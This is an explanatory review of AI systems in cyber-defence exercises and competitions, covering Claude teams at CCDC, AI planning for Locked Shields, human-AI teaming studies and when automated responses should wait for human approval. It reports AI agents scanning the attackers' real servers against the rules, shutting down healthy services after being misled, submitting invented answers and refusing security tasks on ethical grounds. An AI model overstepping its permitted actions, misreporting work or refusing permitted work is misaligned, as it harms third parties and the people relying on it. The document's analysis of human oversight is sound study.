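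Defenders built on language models need no training on a particular simulator, and some have done well on realistic ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on several networks with and without an AI defender. In one military scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. Across the scenarios tested, attackers achieved between 0% and 55% of their goals against a defender. A smaller model did much worse defending a company network. It failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as without a defender.

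These results count only the machines or hidden files that the attacker captured. A defender that switched off the whole network would get a perfect result, so these results are not comparable with the costs from CRATE.

Commercial security software also makes it harder to tell how much of a successful defence to credit to the defender and how much to the software. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested two language models as defenders on a network of eight machines running Microsoft Defender XDR. Between attacks, the models chose which of the product's protection rules to switch on. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the automated attacker they used.

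The product recorded 4,758 blocked actions in the attacks that followed the models' changes. Only 51, about 1%, were blocked by rules the models had chosen. Microsoft's automation, which cuts off accounts it flags as compromised, blocked the rest. The models' true share may be somewhat higher, since the product reports blocks from some rules at most once an hour for each process. The number of blocks is also a crude measure of defence, because nearly all the automation's blocks concerned a single user account.

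The automation was also inconsistent. It blocked 111 actions in one test attack and 991 in another two days later, although nobody had changed its settings and the models had not yet switched on any rules. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain part of the increase. A human team using the same product could likewise get credit for the automation's blocks. To find out what a trainee or an agent contributed, organisers would also need to run the attack several times with only the vendor's automation defending.

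## How do AI teams fare in competitions built for people?

Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has entered AI teams in the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), where the organisers score them alongside students. According to CIAS, the San Antonio centre that organises the competition, all team members must be full-time students, and at most two of the eight can be graduate students. The best teams from the regional finals compete in a national final.

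The 2025 placings in the table come from Anthropic. The March 2026 placing comes from *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), a blog post by one of the attackers, and the April placing comes from The Star. In the last column, the 2025 totals are assumed to include the AI team.

| Date | Competition | AI team's place | Student teams it beat |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8 February 2025 | Western regional qualifier | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 |
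| 28 March 2025 | Western regional final | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| 27–28 March 2026 | Western regional final | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| 24–25 April 2026 | National final | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The human teams in the national final were much stronger than those in the qualifier, so seventh place in April 2026 is probably the best of the four results. Dakota State University won, and UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) reports that the university's team came sixth, one place above the AI. Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026) lists the finalists, so the four teams the AI beat must be among Stanford, Central Florida, DePaul, Colorado Boulder, Massachusetts Lowell and UC Irvine.

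### Were the conditions the same?

In the 2025 qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the students, but the researchers had accidentally handicapped it with an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. It is impossible to tell which mattered more, so Claude's tenth place is weak evidence of how it compares with the students.

In the regional final that March, the students had to protect physical devices, such as vulnerable security cameras, and Claude did not. Anthropic explains that it could not reproduce the human teams' exact setup. The same problem came up a year later, when the AI team had no camera, no thermal printer and no control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant. Not having the panel probably spared it some trouble. Qweary describes an attacker setting off the lights and sirens on the students' panels at will, except where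 a team had unplugged its panel and accepted the loss of points.

The national final took place online, so physical devices should have mattered less. There, two attackers, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, worked only against the AI team. They relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sometimes left it attacking while they went out for food. Having dedicated attackers was standard, since every blue team had between two and four, according to Qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026). Four people attacked the team that finished sixth, including Qweary, who used a swarm of Claude agents. Students had also faced AI-aided attacks before the national final. The attackers at the Northeast regional final had spent more than $3,000 on Claude, according to NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026).

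The AI team therefore faced a small group of attackers for this event. A bigger problem for comparing teams is that each faced different attackers, who did not follow a fixed script like the one that kept the load equal in Brno. At the 2026 western final, the red team's leader also raised or lowered the pressure on particular teams during the competition.

The AI team also had more workers, running up to 32 agents in the national final, or four for every student on a rival team. At the western final it had unlimited use of Claude, while each student team had a sponsored allowance of $100, so the contest was not purely between AI and humans. These differences do not make the result unfair, since an organisation choosing between people and software could also run 32 agents. But a placing does not measure how well the agents perform for their cost, or how well one agent compares with one student.

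### Services, paperwork and fish

Anthropic reports that in 2025 Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. It had divided the work among agents with separate roles, such as securing the machines and responding to incidents. But at the 2026 western final, according to Qweary, the AI team did worse than most of the student teams both on keeping services up and on points lost to attackers.

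The AI team still came fifth of nine, so the business tasks presumably helped. Qweary believes that it completed more of these tasks than the other teams combined, although the organisers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. Qweary's comparison is hard to take literally, because all the teams received the same tasks, apart from those that needed the missing devices. The AI could have outdone the eight student teams combined only if the students had skipped nearly everything, or if it had submitted several answers to the same task. Either way, somebody in a real company would have had to read all its answers to find the usable ones.

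In the best-known failure, in 2025, a server in the western regional competition played an animation of an aquarium, with fish made of text characters, whenever anyone logged in. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and the animation filled Claude's. The software around the model summarised the contents, as it always did when the window was full, and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude. The summary covered the fish but not the attempt to log in, so the new copy did not continue it, and Claude never got into the server. In Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, the Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas points out that a person would just press Control+C to stop the animation.

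A tool that cut off very long output would probably have solved this, so the failure was partly in the software around the model. In another failure, during a qualifying competition, Claude drifted into vaguely philosophical musings and stopped working after many rounds of summarising its own progress. Anthropic does not fully understand why.

These early entries generally did poorly on long tasks. In June 2025 Claude entered a puzzle contest that Airbnb hosted for technology companies. It was in fourth place after the first hour, with 13 of the 30 challenges solved, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Defending a network for 16 hours is more like those two days than the first hour. Even in puzzle contests, the best human team still solved more challenges than the best AI team, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec,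 2026).

In March 2026 the attackers found a different weakness. The organisers had asked each team to print a message, and the AI team printed a boastful letter to the red team. The letter misidentified a network address as the attackers' control server and listed a hidden account that the agents had found. Qweary had planted that account as a decoy, hoping the defenders would remove it and feel safe while better-hidden ways in remained.

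The red team wrote back that the address was wrong and suggested that the agents look more closely at their own services and files. Another attacker then took down the team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring services but then shut down healthy ones, apparently to remove intruders they now believed were there. Recovery took a long time. Qweary blames the message, which seems likely, although the router failure and the real intrusions could also have contributed.

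People fall for such tricks as well. At the national final, attackers posed as organisers in a chat program and got a student team to hand over one username and password. The agents did more harm when they were tricked, taking down part of their own network. The AI team also began scanning the attackers' real servers, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to step in. On a company network, the same action could probe a machine belonging to an innocent third party.

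Much less is known about how the agents behaved at the national final. The Star reports that one of Cowen's bots detected new software on a blue team's system, looked up the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other bots. Cowen was assigned to attack the AI team, so it was presumably that team that made the elementary mistake of leaving the default password in place.

### How much a trainer can learn from a placing

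For a trainer, the April result is mainly useful as a guide to the AI's strength as an opponent. Its student rivals were not typical trainees. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) reports that, before the final, the winners had entered several other competitions and won a national incident-response final. UT San Antonio's captain says that her team members had a list of actions ready to start as soon as they got to the keyboard. An AI team that beats four teams at this level would probably beat most beginners under similar rules, so a trainer who wants an even contest might have to limit what the AI can do.

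The AI's seventh place only ranks it against other teams under the same heavy attack, so it doesn't show whether the AI would keep a network safe. Qweary calls the sixth-placed team the best blue team he or she had ever faced, and it was the first to find a piece of malware that the attackers had planted on every team's network. When the malware went off, services failed on almost every other team's network, apparently including the AI's. Yet the attackers had taken control of even this team's Windows domain, the system that manages its users and computers, within 15 minutes. The team ended with fewer than 1,000 points for its services, while the attackers' accepted reports against it were worth more than 2,500.

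A placing also doesn't show what the AI is good at. The AI team at the western final beat half the students there, but it would have disappointed a trainer who wanted students to practise against a rival that never lets a service drop. The separate scores and a log of what the agents did would be much more useful. The students' own lessons were this specific. UT San Antonio's team concluded that it needed better monitoring of network traffic and tighter separation between parts of its network, neither of which anyone could work out from a placing of sixth.

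The results contain no evidence about learning, because the organisers ranked the teams but nobody tested whether students who had competed against an AI team defended better afterwards than students who had not.

### Defence plans for Locked Shields 2025

An AI can also help before the attack by planning the defence. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi and Moilanen, University of Jyväskylä, Finland, 2026) compared AI-written plans with those of the 17 human teams at Locked Shields 2025. The agents received the same kind of material as the teams, including the scenario and the order that set out their mission. The study concentrated on two decisions a team leader has to make: what to protect first and how to divide up the people.

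The researchers built five versions of a planning agent. The simplest had only a short instruction. Later versions had more careful instructions, a searchable store of documents, and the most relevant facts pasted into the instructions. The fifth also had a "wargamer" tool that looked for weaknesses in the plan and suggested improvements. Each version ran on three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model. The researchers ran every combination three times and kept the best response from each, for a total of 15 plans.

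Three professionals who had led their countries' Locked Shields teams judged the plans. The fourth version produced the best plan, which scored 7 out of 10 overall and about 80% on whether a team could carry it out, roughly equivalent to two judges answering "yes" and one "partially". With GPT-5, this version also got full marks for its choice of what to protect. The other versions invented some of the systems to be defended or left some out. The wargamer made the plan worse, because the fifth version's plan focused on technical details, some of them invented, and no longer listed all the systems.

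The agents were poor at staffing, proposing teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. If the exercise's 4,000 or so participants were spread evenly over the 17 teams, a real team had about 235 people and the agents proposed about 35. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models had learned from older accounts of Locked Shields, which has grown more than tenfold in ten years. The most successful human teams were 23% smaller than average, so smaller teams are not necessarily worse, but even these would have had about 180 people. Fourteen of the agents' 15 plans also had few layers of command, perhaps because a team of 35 needs fewer, while more than 81% of the human teams put operations leaders between the commander and the squads.

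The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not have the human plans and reconstructed the main decisions from teams' post-exercise reports. The judges scored only the AI's plans, so human plans might have scored higher or lower. No team used any of the AI's plans. The paper concludes that AI can significantly speed up planning, but it does not report how long people or agents took, or how long a person would need to correct an agent's invented systems. It does show that a 2025 model could write a draft that experienced leaders considered reasonable, provided somebody had selected the relevant facts for it and checked the staffing.

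### Competitions since April 2026

No competition since April seems to have published a placing for an all-AI blue team. The closest case is Standoff, a Russian exercise held in October 2026. Security teams from companies and public bodies spent eight hours reconstructing attacks by people and by AI agents, and an AI system, MaxPatrol O2, investigated the same incidents. Positive Technologies makes the system and ran the exercise. CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* (2026) quotes one of the company's directors as saying that the event confirmed AI's ability to take on intellectual work in defence. But Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that the organisers published neither a placing nor comparable points for MaxPatrol O2.

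Reports on other events do not mention AI blue teams. *Blue Team at Purdue wins DOE 2026 CyberForce Competition* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) describes a contest among 96 student teams on 13 and 14 November and mentions no AI team. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the exercise introduced AI agents that month, but for training in attack.

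Developers have since released stronger models. In November 2026, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). An AI team built on current models would probably defend a network better than the one in April did. Its placing might improve much less, because the attackers and the student teams can use the new models too. The AI team rose one place between the western finals of 2025 and 2026, despite rapid progress in AI during that year.

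## Do people defend better with an AI on the team?

To find out whether an AI helps the people it works with, researchers have to randomly choose which teams get one, then compare how well the teams with and without an AI defend. An experiment at a NATO exercise in 2022 had this design, but only six teams took part. An all-AI team's ranking does not answer the question, because the team has no human members.

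### Six teams at Cyber Coalition 2022

Each team set up the computers of an imaginary military base and tried to keep them running, along with the small power grid that supplied them. A power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the US research centre that developed the AI. The teams also attacked one another. They worked remotely from several countries and had not seen the scenario or the networks before.

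Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of an autonomous intelligent cyberdefense agent at NATO cyber coalition exercise* that three of the teams, picked at random, received a prototype called AICA (Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent). AICA collected network data and built a *knowledge graph*, a map of how attack patterns, traffic and the machines under attack are related.

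All six teams kept their power on, so that result doesn't show whether the AI helped. The researchers also measured the total uptime of each team's systems and asked the teams for their own assessments. Argonne reports that the prototype helped its users understand the attacks and the attackers, but doesn't report that it increased uptime. Argonne published its account before the full analysis, but a laboratory announcing its own software would probably have mentioned a clear improvement.

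Even if the three teams with the AI had taken the top three places, that would have been weak evidence that it helped. There are 20 ways to pick three teams out of six, so this result would occur one time in 20 if the AI made no difference. The teams' results also depended on one another. If the AI had saved a team some work, the team could have moved people to attack, making the teams without the AI look worse at defending.

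Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the prototype acted or only advised. SoS-VO's *NATO Tests AI's Ability to Protect Critical Infrastructure Against Cyberattacks* (2023), a summary of press coverage, describes AI that can act without human intervention. Argonne describes software that advises users on next steps. Blakely and colleagues list automated responses among what needed improvement, so the prototype apparently had some. Most likely it could carry out a few responses but mainly gave the teams information and advice.

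### Defence games

Games in a web browser can have far more players than a NATO exercise. In most of them, though, people and machines play separately.

In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023), people defended a simulated manufacturing company's network of seven machines. The attacker breaks into a staff computer and moves towards the server that runs the company's operations. Each turn, the player sees a table of recent activity and picks one of four actions: monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove malicious software from it, or restore it. Players lose points for every machine on which the attacker has administrator access.

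The researchers recruited 120 people online and randomly assigned each of them to play against one of two automated attackers. The first, Beeline, goes straight for the main server. The second, Meander, takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. Everyone played seven games of 25 turns.

| Average per game | Against Beeline | Against Meander |
|---|---:|---:|
| Points lost | 56 | 35 |
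| Points a completely passive player would lose | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the main server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Turns needed to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Players lost more points to Beeline than to Meander, but Beeline can also do more damage. In both groups, players lost about 35% of what they would have lost by doing nothing. Those who faced Beeline improved from game to game because they learned its route and acted before it arrived, while the Meander group started with smaller losses and hardly improved. Only 12 of the 120 players had more than five years' experience in network security and a related master's degree, so these figures describe beginners.

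*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) then compared human players with a program designed to make decisions the way people do. The program stores past situations, its actions and their results, and tends to choose actions that worked well in similar situations. Like the people, it lost more to Beeline at first and then improved. People learned much faster, playing seven games while each copy of the program played 2,000.

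Du and colleagues see the program as a step towards agents that can work with people. An AI that learns as people do might be easier for a teammate to predict. It might also make the same mistakes as its teammate, and then neither would catch the other's errors. The experiment could not test either possibility because nobody played alongside the program.

The Rutgers game came closer to a comparison with and without AI, because Aref and colleagues gave half their players forecasts from the model behind the better automated defender. The forecasts did not reliably improve performance.

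*A Cybersecurity Game to Probe Human-AI Teaming*, by Olla, Hand and colleagues, describes a game from the University of Nevada in which each player has two teammates, one presented as an AI and the other as a human. The player sets a firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted traffic. Malicious packets have a particular size, colour and shape, with three options for each. The player can look up these properties or accept a teammate's suggestion. The software simulates both teammates, and in the study each was right 80% of the time.

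Of 27 students, 18 said they had mainly chosen the AI, and about half expected it to be more accurate. If students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Seven students did not believe that they had one human teammate and one AI. These results are only slight evidence that students prefer AI advice. The study did not compare scores with and without a teammate, so it provides no evidence that the advice helps. A more useful test would make one teammate more accurate than the other, which the game allows. Players with calibrated trust would then switch to the more accurate teammate, whether it was labelled human or AI.

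### A teammate called Alice

An AI can also change how its human teammates behave. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the view. In twelve teams, the third member was "Alice", an experimenter who knew the task well but whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. The other ten teams had no supposed AI.

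The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings, even though they included an expert. The difference was significant with medium and small rings, but could have been chance with large ones. It was unclear in the first of three sessions and clear in the second and third, so practice did not remove it. People rated Alice as more helpful and trustworthy as the sessions went on, yet their teams still did worse. Favourable ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring team performance.

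People who flew with Alice spoke less and moved their controls more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that these participants were compensating for weaknesses they thought the AI had. Less talk cannot fully explain why the all-human teams did better, because they were also clearly ahead in trials where no one was allowed to speak.

The experiment does not prove that the label "AI" caused the worse results, because the two kinds of team differed in other ways. The third member of an all-human team was a newcomer who learned the task along with the others. The person playing Alice was trained to behave consistently throughout, and a partner who does not adapt may be harder to work with. The researchers also tested the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the second phase, so they did not randomly assign participants to fly with Alice. A better experiment would have given every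 team the same expert and changed only how that person was introduced.

*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes a study closer to that design. All 46 teams were entirely human, but the researchers led some teams to believe that one or more teammates were machines. In interviews afterwards, these teams described their teamwork differently from the others, so the belief seems to matter, although the interviews did not measure how much it affects results.

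Steering one spacecraft takes constant coordination, but members of a blue team often work on different machines for minutes at a time, so an awkward teammate might do less harm on a blue team. The harm would probably be greatest when several people are working on the same incident, for example if an AI restores a server that a colleague is still examining.

Research from other fields also suggests that results depend on how people and AI work together. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments and concluded that teams work best when people know what to expect from the AI and can change how much they delegate as the task changes. They did not rate the quality of the studies, so their conclusion summarises reported findings more than it tests them. They also cite a health-care review in which AI often improved clinicians'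 performance but rarely produced "strong complementarity", which usually means that the person and AI together outperform either one alone.

### People and AI in puzzle contests

Studies of security work often leave out the second comparison, with the AI alone. A capture-the-flag contest held on a US university campus included it. In this kind of contest, teams solve separate security puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or getting past a website's defences. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, called the flag, which a team finds to prove it has solved the puzzle.

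*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 of the 95 people who entered a cybersecurity competition. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. They had 24 hours to work on 17 new puzzles and could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations, which came to 2,299 messages.

Before the contest, participants said they planned to work with the assistant step by step. During the contest, many teams gave it larger and larger pieces of work, and some handed over whole puzzles. Yet participants trusted its output less afterwards than before. They complained of faulty reasoning, invented facts, code that did not run and refusals to help on ethical grounds. Only 44% still planned to use AI for security work.

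In a contest, it makes sense for teams to delegate more to an AI while trusting it less. A team that is stuck on a puzzle loses little by handing it to an AI, even one that is usually wrong.

How much the assistant helped people depended on what they knew. Experienced participants supplied technical details and usually got better answers. Novices often repeated a request hoping for a different answer, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". Some people who knew little about the puzzles but had often used AI for security problems still scored competitively.

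The researchers also had AI agents attempt the same puzzles alone, pairing each of four agent programs with each of three Claude models. The best of the twelve combinations scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96 to run. Tang and colleagues conclude that people often limited the results by giving the assistant vague instructions and too little context.

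That is plausible, but the agents also chose and ran their own tools, so clearer instructions may not be the only reason they did well. Second place also somewhat overstates how well the agents did, because it was the best result from twelve attempts. Other combinations did much worse, especially those with weaker models or a limited set of tools.

The contest also cannot show whether the assistant helped people, because no group had to work without AI. The 54 entrants outside the study would be a poor substitute, since they had not volunteered for the study and may have used their own AI tools. People who lost to the best agent could still have done better with the assistant than without it.

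Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a larger contest that did have human teams for comparison. In it, 120 teams of AI agents working under human oversight and 958 human teams faced 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. Across all teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate, but among the top 5% it was only 1.69 times as high. This suggests that AI helps weak teams more than strong ones. But nobody assigned teams to use AI, and many of the human teams that solved nothing may have been beginners or given up early.

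Delegating to an AI is riskier in live defence than in these contests, which are made of puzzles. In a contest, a flag immediately confirms a correct answer, and a wrong attempt only wastes time. Defenders of a live network have no such confirmation that the last intruder has gone, and an AI may shut down healthy machines, as the trained agents often did on the Swedish range.

Tang and colleagues found that some puzzles were hard for people and easy for agents, while others were the reverse. They suggest letting an agent do most of the work while a person checks results and occasionally steers it. If the same is true of defence tasks, a mixed team could beat both people and AI working alone, but the contest did not test such teams.

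### AI tools in the 2026 exercises

Exercise organisers have started to hand out AI tools without waiting for better experiments. The largest documented case is Defence Cyber Marvel, a UK Ministry of Defence exercise held on 9–13 February 2026 with more than 2,500 participants from 29 countries. Most of what is known about its AI comes from suppliers. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes the tools from the software company Elastic.

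Every blue team had a chat assistant that could explain an alert, suggest what to investigate and recommend how to fix a problem. Each team also had a tool that grouped alerts into probable attacks, for instance by linking 15 alerts to an intruder's movement from one machine to another. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old by then. The teams also had automation software from another supplier, Tines, which could use the same model to add information to alerts and help with triage. Day and Spiva report in *Tines Joins Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 in Singapore* that the company installed more than 40 copies.

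Garside calls the alert-grouping tool "transformative", but the evidence covers only how much the AI services were used. Participants and staff had 2,797 conversations with these services, which processed 785 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That is about one conversation per participant in five days, so most people can't have relied on the chat assistant very heavily.

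The exercise could not show how much the tools helped, because every blue team had them. The red team had its own AI assistant, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. The white team used a third assistant to check the blue teams' reports against the scoring rules. The organisers could trace every request to a team, so they could find out whether the teams that used the AI most scored best. But a team in trouble may ask for more help, which would make the AI look useless or even harmful. Giving the tools to half the teams on one day and to the other half on the next would be more informative.

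The organisers also limited the automation for most of the exercise. Elastic's endpoint software could raise alerts but not block anything, and the functions that search a computer's memory for malicious code were off. Garside explains that the software would otherwise have found most of the red team's hidden programs and spoiled the exercise for them. Near the end, the organisers let the blue teams switch on blocking, and the red team complained in the exercise chat about losing access. Until then, the trainees did by hand some of the work that software would do in an organisation that left blocking on. They got more practice at finding intruders, but less at working alongside automated responses.

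Suppliers' accounts of Locked Shields 2026 have similar gaps. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* states that the company's model supported more than 60 analysts at once, processed 3.5 billion tokens and sped up the response to attacks on the power grid. That is over four times as many tokens as at Defence Cyber Marvel, for far fewer people. A token count doesn't measure whether the analysts made better decisions, since an AI can also use many tokens investigating false alarms.

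Pihelgas, who works for the software company Dynatrace, describes experiments with AI defenders in which several machines had the same weakness. The agent on each machine found it separately, some later than others. If the first agent had shared its discovery, the others could have found the weakness much sooner. Pihelgas expects future teams to use several specialised agents for detection, log analysis and advice on repairs. A person supervising them would have to keep track of what information each one had.

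Students also have AI help, but every student team at the Western Regional final in March 2026 had the same Claude allowance, so their placings do not show how much Claude helped.

The US Army has so far explored the subject in a tabletop exercise. In April 2026, it brought technology executives and military officials together to talk through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). They discussed how AI agents could help fend off continuous attacks, but did not defend a network.

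### Why Cyber Coalition 2026 had no AI

Cyber Coalition, which hosted the experiment in 2022, ran without AI in 2026. The Irish Times reports that security and ethical concerns made the planners hesitate. It doesn't specify the concerns, but its description of the exercise suggests a possible security problem. Teams had defended an imaginary ally in earlier years, but in 2026 they defended digital versions of their own countries, in scenarios that national planners had adapted to their real infrastructure. The Irish group included 18 people from the electricity company ESB. Anything they typed into an outside company's model could have revealed how a real power grid works and where it is weak.

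The exercise also involved sensitive NATO material. NATO's Cyber Security Centre wrote the malware for one scenario about a compromised anti-drone system, according to Fakti's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026).

Defence Cyber Marvel shows one way to reduce such risks. Its AI ran in a London data centre, staff logged every request, and filters blocked personal data and any discussion of real classified operations. The exercise also took place in a fictional setting, so there was less to leak. But the filters treated Internet addresses as personal data, which could have made it harder for an analyst to ask about an attacker's address.

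The ethical concern is harder to interpret. It may be about letting software act without a person's approval, but that would not rule out an AI that only gives advice. NATO has been cautious even with AI advisers, and by December 2025 it had not yet used its chatbot for commanders in an exercise. However, tportal reports that Alberto Domingo, a co-author of the 2022 experiment, saw great potential in the chatbot.

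## Which automated responses should wait for a person, and how is that oversight tested?

An AI defender that isolates a laptop at the first sign of an attack may stop an intruder within seconds, or it may cut off an accountant running payroll because of a false alarm. Asking a person first prevents some of these mistakes but gives a real intruder more time.

### Approving, undoing and delegating

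An organisation can divide decisions about automated responses between people and software in three main ways. The software can propose a response and wait until a person approves it. It can act at once and leave a person to stop or undo the action. Or it can act alone within set limits, for example by isolating laptops but never servers.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a version in 2000. In that version, software at level 5 acts only if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object, at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone. The 2000 paper also split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it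 out, each of which can have its own level. An EDR product might collect data without supervision but need approval to isolate a machine.

As a compromise, an agent can act unless someone objects within a time limit, but this only provides oversight if somebody is free to object. If an agent announces that it will isolate a server in two minutes and everyone is busy, it will do so without anyone having reviewed the decision.

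Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, adapted such scales to the SOC and proposed four roles for agents. An Assistant only recommends, while an Auto-Pilot carries out scripted actions in routine cases. A Companion works through harder cases with an analyst, and an Operator decides and acts within limits that people have set, for example to contain an attack in progress. They consider functions best suited to automation when they are quick, undemanding and manageable by one person, and conclude that very few of the 29 SOC functions they list meet these conditions. They add a thirtieth function, supervising the agents, in which junior analysts would approve containment steps and the most senior staff would design the limits.

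The scheme is still a proposal and has yet to be tested in working SOCs. A role is also too broad to determine whether a particular action needs approval. Yaich and colleagues themselves note that the right level of autonomy can change between phases of the same task. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) instead suggest that autonomy could depend on how complex the action is and how much harm a mistake would do. They add that even human defenders are rarely free to act without further approval.

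### When to act without asking

The rule for escalating alerts also works for automated responses if *C* is the harm done by isolating a healthy machine and *H* is the harm a real attacker does while the software waits for an answer. Acting at once does less harm on average when *p*, the probability of a real attack, is above *C*/(*C* + *H*).

| | Office laptop | Server that everyone logs in through |
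|---|---:|---:|
| *C*, cost of a needless isolation | 1 | 90 |
| *H*, harm done while waiting | 9 | 30 |
| Act without asking above | 10% | 75% |
| Average cost of acting if *p* is 60% | 0.4 | 36 |
| Average cost of waiting if *p* is 60% | 5.4 | 18 |

An intruder does more harm on the server than on the laptop, but isolating the server over a false alarm locks everyone out. If the software is 60% confident that there is an intruder, it should therefore isolate the laptop at once but ask a person before isolating the server.

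*H* depends on how quickly somebody answers. Suppose the harm builds up steadily and after 30 minutes reaches 9 on the laptop and 30 on the server. If a person answers the laptop request in two minutes, *H* is 0.6 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 63%. If nobody sees the server request for two hours, *H* is 120 and the threshold falls from 75% to 43%. An agent might therefore reasonably act at night on an alert that it would refer to a person during the day.

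An attack can do most of its harm at once. On the eve of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia attacked Ukrainian computers with a program that deletes the software they need to start up. In such a case, a person's answer after ten minutes may be no better than one after an hour. Other attacks leave time to ask a person. Lohn and colleagues note that copying large files takes a while, and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection.

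The calculation also assumes that the person gives the right answer. Analysts in the Microsoft trial accepted about half of the agent's false alarms. If an approver also accepted half of the needless isolations, waiting would avoid only half of *C*, and the threshold for the server would fall from 75% to 60%. Yaich and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They did worse in decision tasks, so adding an approval step does not automatically make a response safer.

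Asking also takes up an analyst's time. Let *A* be that loss and *M* the harm from an attack that nobody ever stops. Asking is better than ignoring the alert when *p* is above *A*/(*M* − *H*), and acting at once is better than asking when *p* is above (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *H*). Suppose *A* is 0.2 for both machines and *M* is 20 for the laptop and 300 for the server. Asking is then the best choice for the laptop only when *p* is between about 2% and 8%, but for the server it is best between about 0.1% and 75%. People who approve responses should therefore spend nearly all their time on important machines.

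### How many requests can people answer?

If agents send 60 requests an hour and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes 240 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy four people fully. But requests arrive unevenly, so four people would sometimes be idle and could not make up the lost time, and the queue would keep growing. With five people, a request would wait slightly over two minutes on average before anyone opened it, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals. Real attacks tend to cause bursts of alerts, so waits would be longest during an attack, when delay does the most harm.

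Sixty requests an hour is not many for a large exercise. Even with no real attacks, software would have to filter out 94% of the about 1,000 false alerts an hour in the Locked Shields example to get down to 60.

Anthropic ran into a similar limit with the environments it uses to train models. Automated checks flagged faults, and a person had to rule on each flagged environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and the company froze changes to the environments for about a month. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

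The cost rule can reduce the number of requests. If 50 of the 60 requests concern laptops above the threshold, the software can isolate those laptops without asking. The remaining ten take one person 40 minutes of each hour. Somebody still has to check the 50 isolations afterwards, but a late check no longer gives an intruder more time. It only keeps some innocent employees off the network for longer, which raises *C* a little.

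An organisation could also let agents do more when its analysts are busy. Yaich and colleagues describe an earlier framework that adjusted agents' autonomy to analysts' workload and reduced self-reported fatigue by 30% in triage exercises. This fits the cost rule because a busy team responds more slowly. But less tired analysts do not necessarily make better decisions, and an attacker could flood the team with alerts to make the agents act on their own.

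### Limits on what an agent may do

A mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. A wrongly isolated laptop can be reconnected in a moment, but a wiped disk can't be recovered without a backup. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, possible impact and reversibility. A person should approve system resets, the deletion of important records and any request to delete logs. People, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval.

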